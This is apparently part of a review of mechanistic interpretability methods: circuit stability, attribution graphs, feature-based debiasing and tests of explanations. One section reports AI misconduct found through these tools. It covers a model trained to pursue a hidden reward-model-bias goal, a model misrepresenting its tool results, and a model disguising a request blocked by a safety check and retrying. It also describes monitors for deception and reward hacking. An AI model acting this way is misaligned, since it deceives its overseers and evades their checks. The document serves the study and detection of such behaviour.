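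When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges, they could not find a circuit that exceeded 80% accuracy on the full set of sentences, but they did find good circuits for each order of the names separately. The three edges were necessary only for a circuit that had to handle both orders. This fits the evidence from Franco and colleagues that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently.

Stricter criteria reduce the ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required a circuit only to give the right answer, the two least similar circuits for indirect objects overlapped by 6.4%. When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. Some of that overlap may come from edges that have little to do with choosing between Mary and John, because matching the whole vocabulary brings those in too.

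Another remedy is to test more interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy model in which two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, and a preference for small circuits doesn't help choose between A and B. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real model output 1, but a circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention correctly. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

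Researchers can also disagree about whether uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that any circuit that lets someone change a behaviour may be enough for that purpose. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that a circuit is the mechanism, because two circuits that describe different computations can't both be correct descriptions of what the model does.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

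A circuit can also vary because the researchers used too few examples, which is a separate problem from non-identifiability and can be reduced with more data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one by picking examples at random, with repeats allowed. They drew 100 datasets for each of three standard tasks in three models and ran the whole circuit search on each dataset. Pairs of circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

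One cause is that an edge's effect differs between prompts, even when researchers measure it exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When the effect was estimated with plain gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The method's settings also affect which edges end up in the circuit. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the integrated-gradients method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three in common, even though both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

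These results partly reflect the poor quality of the circuits. The bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs on average, and it is not very surprising that searches with such a high failure rate fail in different ways. Still, the bootstrap is easy to apply to automatically found behaviours, and it is most useful for small clusters. The variance study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8. Many cluster circuits would probably score below that, because each bootstrap sample from a cluster of 25 tokens would leave out about nine tokens.

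### The same problems with chosen tasks

The evidence about specificity, non-identifiability and stability comes almost entirely from tasks that people chose, so it gives no reason to trust circuits for automatically found behaviours less than the published examples. If anything, it lowers the standard those circuits have to meet, because the circuits for indirect objects and addition have the same weaknesses.

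Clustering by gradients uses the model's internals twice, first to define the behaviour and then to find its circuit. Chosen tasks avoid this because a person can define "sentences with a repeated name" without looking inside the model. Chosen tasks lose this advantage if the person then narrows the dataset to get a cleaner circuit.

A circuit can pass a test by luck whether it was found by hand or by an automatic search, but luck is easier to correct for in automatic searches. The correction depends on how many circuits were tried. An algorithm that tests 5,000 circuits leaves a record of that number, but the number of attempts behind a hand-built circuit may be unknown.

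## Whether anyone can say what the circuit does

A circuit can pass every causal test and outperform every control without explaining how the model arrives at its output. If removing a certain feature reliably stops a model from predicting "to", but nobody can work out what the feature responds to, researchers know where to intervene but still can't explain how the model makes that prediction.

When researchers choose a task themselves, they usually have a hypothesis before they see the circuit. When a behaviour is found automatically, someone has to come up with an explanation after seeing the circuit. The usual method is to read the texts on which each feature is most active and check which tokens it makes more or less likely. This works better for SAE features than for neurons. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons,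 and features from circuits more interpretable than random features. But labelling each feature doesn't explain how the features produce the output together.

### Five everyday prompts

David Udell and colleagues tried to write such accounts for ordinary text. In a project for SPAR, an AI safety mentorship programme, they replicated Marks and colleagues' circuit search on GPT-2 small. They kept the features with the highest attribution scores at every stage of the model and estimated how strongly those features affected one another. They also corrected for double counting. If feature A affects feature C both directly and through feature B, the edge from A to C should include only the direct effect.

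For each of five prompts, they then asked whether the most important feature just before the output made sense of the model's prediction:

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | various surnames of Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | capitalised transition words |
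| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | computer code |

Udell and colleagues count two matches, for the parenthesis and for "question". A more generous judge might give some credit for the surnames, which greatly narrow the answer. On the other hand, the model gave "question" a probability of only 6%. Only the first three predictions were confident enough to pass the looser of the filters Marks and colleagues applied to their clusters, and the top feature matched one of those three.

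The earlier features were even less helpful. For each of the two matches, Udell and colleagues looked up the strongest influence from each of three earlier stages. Two of the three features had no clear meaning, and the third concerned casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones were the same for both prompts. A feature that helps both to close a bracket and to finish a line of *Hamlet* probably does something very general. The search was likely to pick up such features because it used single prompts with no contrast, which may explain the unhelpful results as much as the SAEs do.

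Udell and colleagues argue that if the last feature before the output explains nothing, the features behind it can't explain anything either. This seems too strict, because many features influence the output at once and the second or third may be readable. They also report that removing a chain of features with a clear meaning changed the predictions in sensible ways, but they couldn't find out why the model had activated those features.

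Five prompts are far too few for a general conclusion, and Udell and colleagues had already used one of them in earlier work. They also studied single prompts, whereas a cluster's circuit averages over many examples, which should remove some of each text's peculiarities. Their SAEs were a basic, older kind, each describing the activations at only one point in the model. Udell and colleagues blame this limitation for the failure and think that readable circuits will need features that span several layers. They cite research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but didn't test the idea on their five prompts.

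### Tracing a single prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. The method needs no dataset, contrast prompt or definition of a task, so researchers can apply it to any prediction.

The first step is to replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder, like an SAE, has only a few features active at a time, but it learns to compute an MLP block's output from its input rather than to reconstruct an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, which shortens the explanation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, but the cross-layer transcoder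 needed only features in the first layer.

The transcoder is imperfect, so Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference on the prompt under study. They also hold the model's attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}, \qquad A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Error nodes and the encodings of the input tokens contribute in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature contributes 2 and an error node contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

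The full graph can have millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

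A result from Ameisen and colleagues gives some support to the guess that features should span layers. On one example prompt, paths made entirely of features carried 61% of the influence on the output with a cross-layer transcoder, but 37% with separate transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. Their comparison did not include the kind of SAE that Udell and colleagues used.

### Testing the graph on the real model

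An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, and tested their hypotheses by intervening on features in the original model.

The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model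 answered "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence, because the account predicted a specific new answer that a wrong account would have been unlikely to predict. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the story to fit. But the interventions are rough. To suppress a feature, they usually pushed it well below zero rather than just turning it off. Some effects on other features also follow automatically from how the intervention is done, and they regard the change in the model's output as the most important check.

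Addition gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, the graph in *Circuit Tracing* contained one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit, which combined to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which ends in 8 as it would if the model added 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiment is better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

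Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs in bulk on an 18-layer research model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, so the graphs are a good but far from perfect guide to which connections matter. They do worse over longer distances. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

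They also ran the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, with no error nodes to correct it. Its top next-token prediction matched the research model's on 50% of prompts. This was a hard test, since they used only tokens that the model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" ones. The clustering methods kept roughly the opposite kind of token.

The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can trace information from one word to another but can't explain why the model moved it there. This omits a large part of the mechanism for a behaviour such as identifying indirect objects, which depends heavily on which name a head attends to.

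### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. They say that even in these cases their explanations cover only a small part of the mechanism.

This is more informative than a list of successes because it shows how many attempts lay behind them. But it isn't a success rate for arbitrary behaviours, because Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts, judged for themselves what was satisfying, and say the share is hard to quantify. It also can't be compared with the 10.3% coverage of the neuron communities, which measures how often a group of neurons passes causal tests, whether or not anyone understands what the group does.

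When the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one to two hours, although testing it takes longer. If failed attempts took as long, each satisfying account would require four to eight hours. That is too slow for thousands of clusters, but about the same as the researcher-day that each circuit takes in weight-sparse models.

The best reason to use such a method on found behaviours is that it can contradict researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise rhyming couplets, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began. Intervening on those features changed the final word, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended naturally in "habit". Researchers who had looked only for improvisation could easily have missed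 this. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

Contrast prompts are still missing, so people now remove by hand the generic features that a contrast would have cancelled out. Lindsey and colleagues note that many features in a graph for addition represent only that the text is about numbers, or that a number should come next. They leave such features out of their simplified diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether these diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, because the omitted parts are necessary even if they are dull. The resulting account is easy to follow but has no faithfulness score of its own.

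Since May 2025, other researchers have been able to draw these graphs for popular models with downloadable weights, using software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Using labels to repair a classifier

Another way to check an interpretation is to use it. Marks and colleagues did this with SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the features in the circuit and removes the ones that should not matter. They used it to remove gender bias from their classifier of professors and nurses.

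The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst of these four groups was 24.4%, much worse than guessing, because the classifier relied mostly on gender.

The 55 features they removed, out of 67 in the circuit, included some that promote words associated with women. To interpret the features, they used general web text and other material from The Pile, with no labelled biographies beyond the original, biased set. The results for profession were as follows:

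| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| After removing the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Removing features chosen by their labels worked better for the worst group than removing features chosen by a calculation on the balanced data. After retraining, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on data without the bias. The same method would not have worked with neurons, because Marks and colleagues found essentially none of them interpretable and gave up trying to choose between them by hand.

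The labels came from one kind of text and correctly predicted what would happen on another. Few interpretations are tested this way. But some of the agreement between the two sets of 55 was unavoidable, since any two sets of 55 features chosen from the same 67 must share at least 43. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would be a useful extra control.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment doesn't fully test this. Although they didn't need labelled counterexamples, they built the data around gender and then judged the features themselves, so they knew what kind of bias to expect. A better test would use a less obvious bias and judges who didn't know what was wrong with the classifier.

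Deciding whether a feature belongs is also easier than explaining a mechanism. A judge has to recognise that a feature concerns gender, but doesn't need to know what activates it or how it affects later features. SHIFT uses the circuit as a list of features to read and ignores its edges. Its success is therefore evidence for the labels, but little evidence about whether anyone understood how the features worked together.

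### Conduct that nobody chose to study

Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on a model with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it to give the kind of answer favoured by flawed reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. After a list of law schools, for example, it would abruptly change the subject. In 50 sampled continuations, 42% mentioned calling the emergency services and 56% encouraged the reader to vote. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

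A second example shows that a weak edge in the graph can still be important. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The path through the bias features was weak, and several unrelated paths promoted chocolate more strongly, yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A small effect can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied.

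In both examples the researchers knew about the goal beforehand, because somebody had put it there. In some work on Anthropic's more recent models, researchers saw the behaviour first and then investigated it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes experiments with attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating its behaviour. It includes case studies of the model misrepresenting the results of its tools and unexpectedly switching language. Nobody would have chosen either behaviour for having a simple algorithm.

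Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers destructive actions and attempts to hide wrongdoing, mostly by early versions of the model. In one episode, a safety check stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, until another check stopped it. During such episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware of acting deceptively, even where their text left this unclear. It also says that a later model, Mythos 5, is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive.

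This evidence avoids part of the selection concern, because the conduct was a problem before anyone knew whether it had a readable cause. But "aware" is a strong word for what active features can establish. A feature labelled "concealment" might be active because the model is hiding something, or because it is processing a situation in which concealment is an obvious possibility. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the model still disguises its request would help distinguish these explanations. Even then, the result would identify one influence on the action, not all the steps that led from the prompt to it.

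Anthropic also monitored the model's activations during training. According to *Section 4b* of an unofficial online summary of the Mythos Preview card, the process started from SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which a feature was in the top 1% of its range, clustered them, and filtered the clusters for worrying behaviour. This resembles the automatic searches for behaviours, but it starts from a list of human concepts, so it is less likely to reveal conduct that nobody has a concept for. It also risks circular reasoning, because if a transcript was flagged for an active deception feature, that activity can't also be independent evidence that the model was being deceptive.

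An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would probably miss many safety-relevant computations, and that a clean result should change our minds only slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and an audit would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a problem is still 7.7%.

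### Explanations written by language models

Thousands of circuits contain too many features for people to label by hand, so language models increasingly write the labels. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested these descriptions in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The first test was whether a neuron is active on text about the concept in its description and on no other text. The second was whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions to which the GPT-4 method assigned the highest confidence made many errors on the first test, and the second showed little or no sign of the predicted causal effects.

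GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL are both old models, and single neurons are harder to describe than features, so we can't infer from the result how well current systems do. But it shows that a description can sound right and fit a neuron's most striking examples, yet fail as a general claim. Two years later, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. Franco and colleagues also used language models to describe signals, and Shilov and colleagues used them to sort neuron communities, so those accounts need the same checks.

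A language model can act as an interpretability agent that forms hypotheses about a circuit, runs experiments and revises its account. Testing such an agent on well-known circuits can mislead, because its training data may include the papers that describe them. An agent that explains the indirect-object circuit correctly could be repeating what Wang and colleagues found. Most automatically found behaviours have no published explanation to repeat, but this also means there is no reference answer, so the evaluation has to compare the agent's account with the model being explained.

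### Predictions about new inputs

The most useful test of an account of a circuit is whether someone can use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs, both normally and after an intervention. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and this test would make them both. It applies equally to accounts written by people and by language models.

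Marks and colleagues explain the cluster of numbered lists by general succession features and narrow features for particular numbers. If they are right, removing the narrow features for 3 should make the model worse at continuing a list from 3 to 4, but not from 7 to 8, while removing the general features should harm both. A vaguer account, such as "this circuit counts upwards", does not predict this difference. The cluster of sentences that continue with "to" allows a similar test. Removing the features that detect a preceding verb or adjective should matter more after "They were excited" than after "They asked us", where an object separates the verb from "to".

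Somebody who has read the account, but hasn't seen the results, could predict the size of each effect. One simple score compares the errors in these predictions with the errors from always guessing the average effect:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat d_i - d_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar d - d_i)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the measured effect on input $i$, $\hat d_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar d$ is the average of the measured effects. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of the right token by 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on four new prompts, and the reader predicted 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The squared errors add up to 0.02, compared with 0.26 for guessing the average, 0.3, every time, so the score is about 0.92. A score of zero would mean the account was no more useful than knowing the average.

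A second reader should make predictions from the examples in the cluster alone, without the account. A person or a language model can predict that "to" is likely after "They were excited" without any information about Pythia-70M, so only the difference between the two readers' scores is evidence for the account. That difference may be small for ordinary outputs. Intervention effects are a better test, because a reader can't work out which features a model uses from a knowledge of English.

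A description in words also helps decide whether a new example belongs to the behaviour, a problem that held-out tests leave unsolved for gradient clusters. If a circuit is described as handling adjectives that take an infinitive, anyone can collect new sentences with such adjectives without looking inside the model, as Shilov and colleagues did with texts that end in "an". This kind of test is impossible if the description leaves out where the behaviour should occur.
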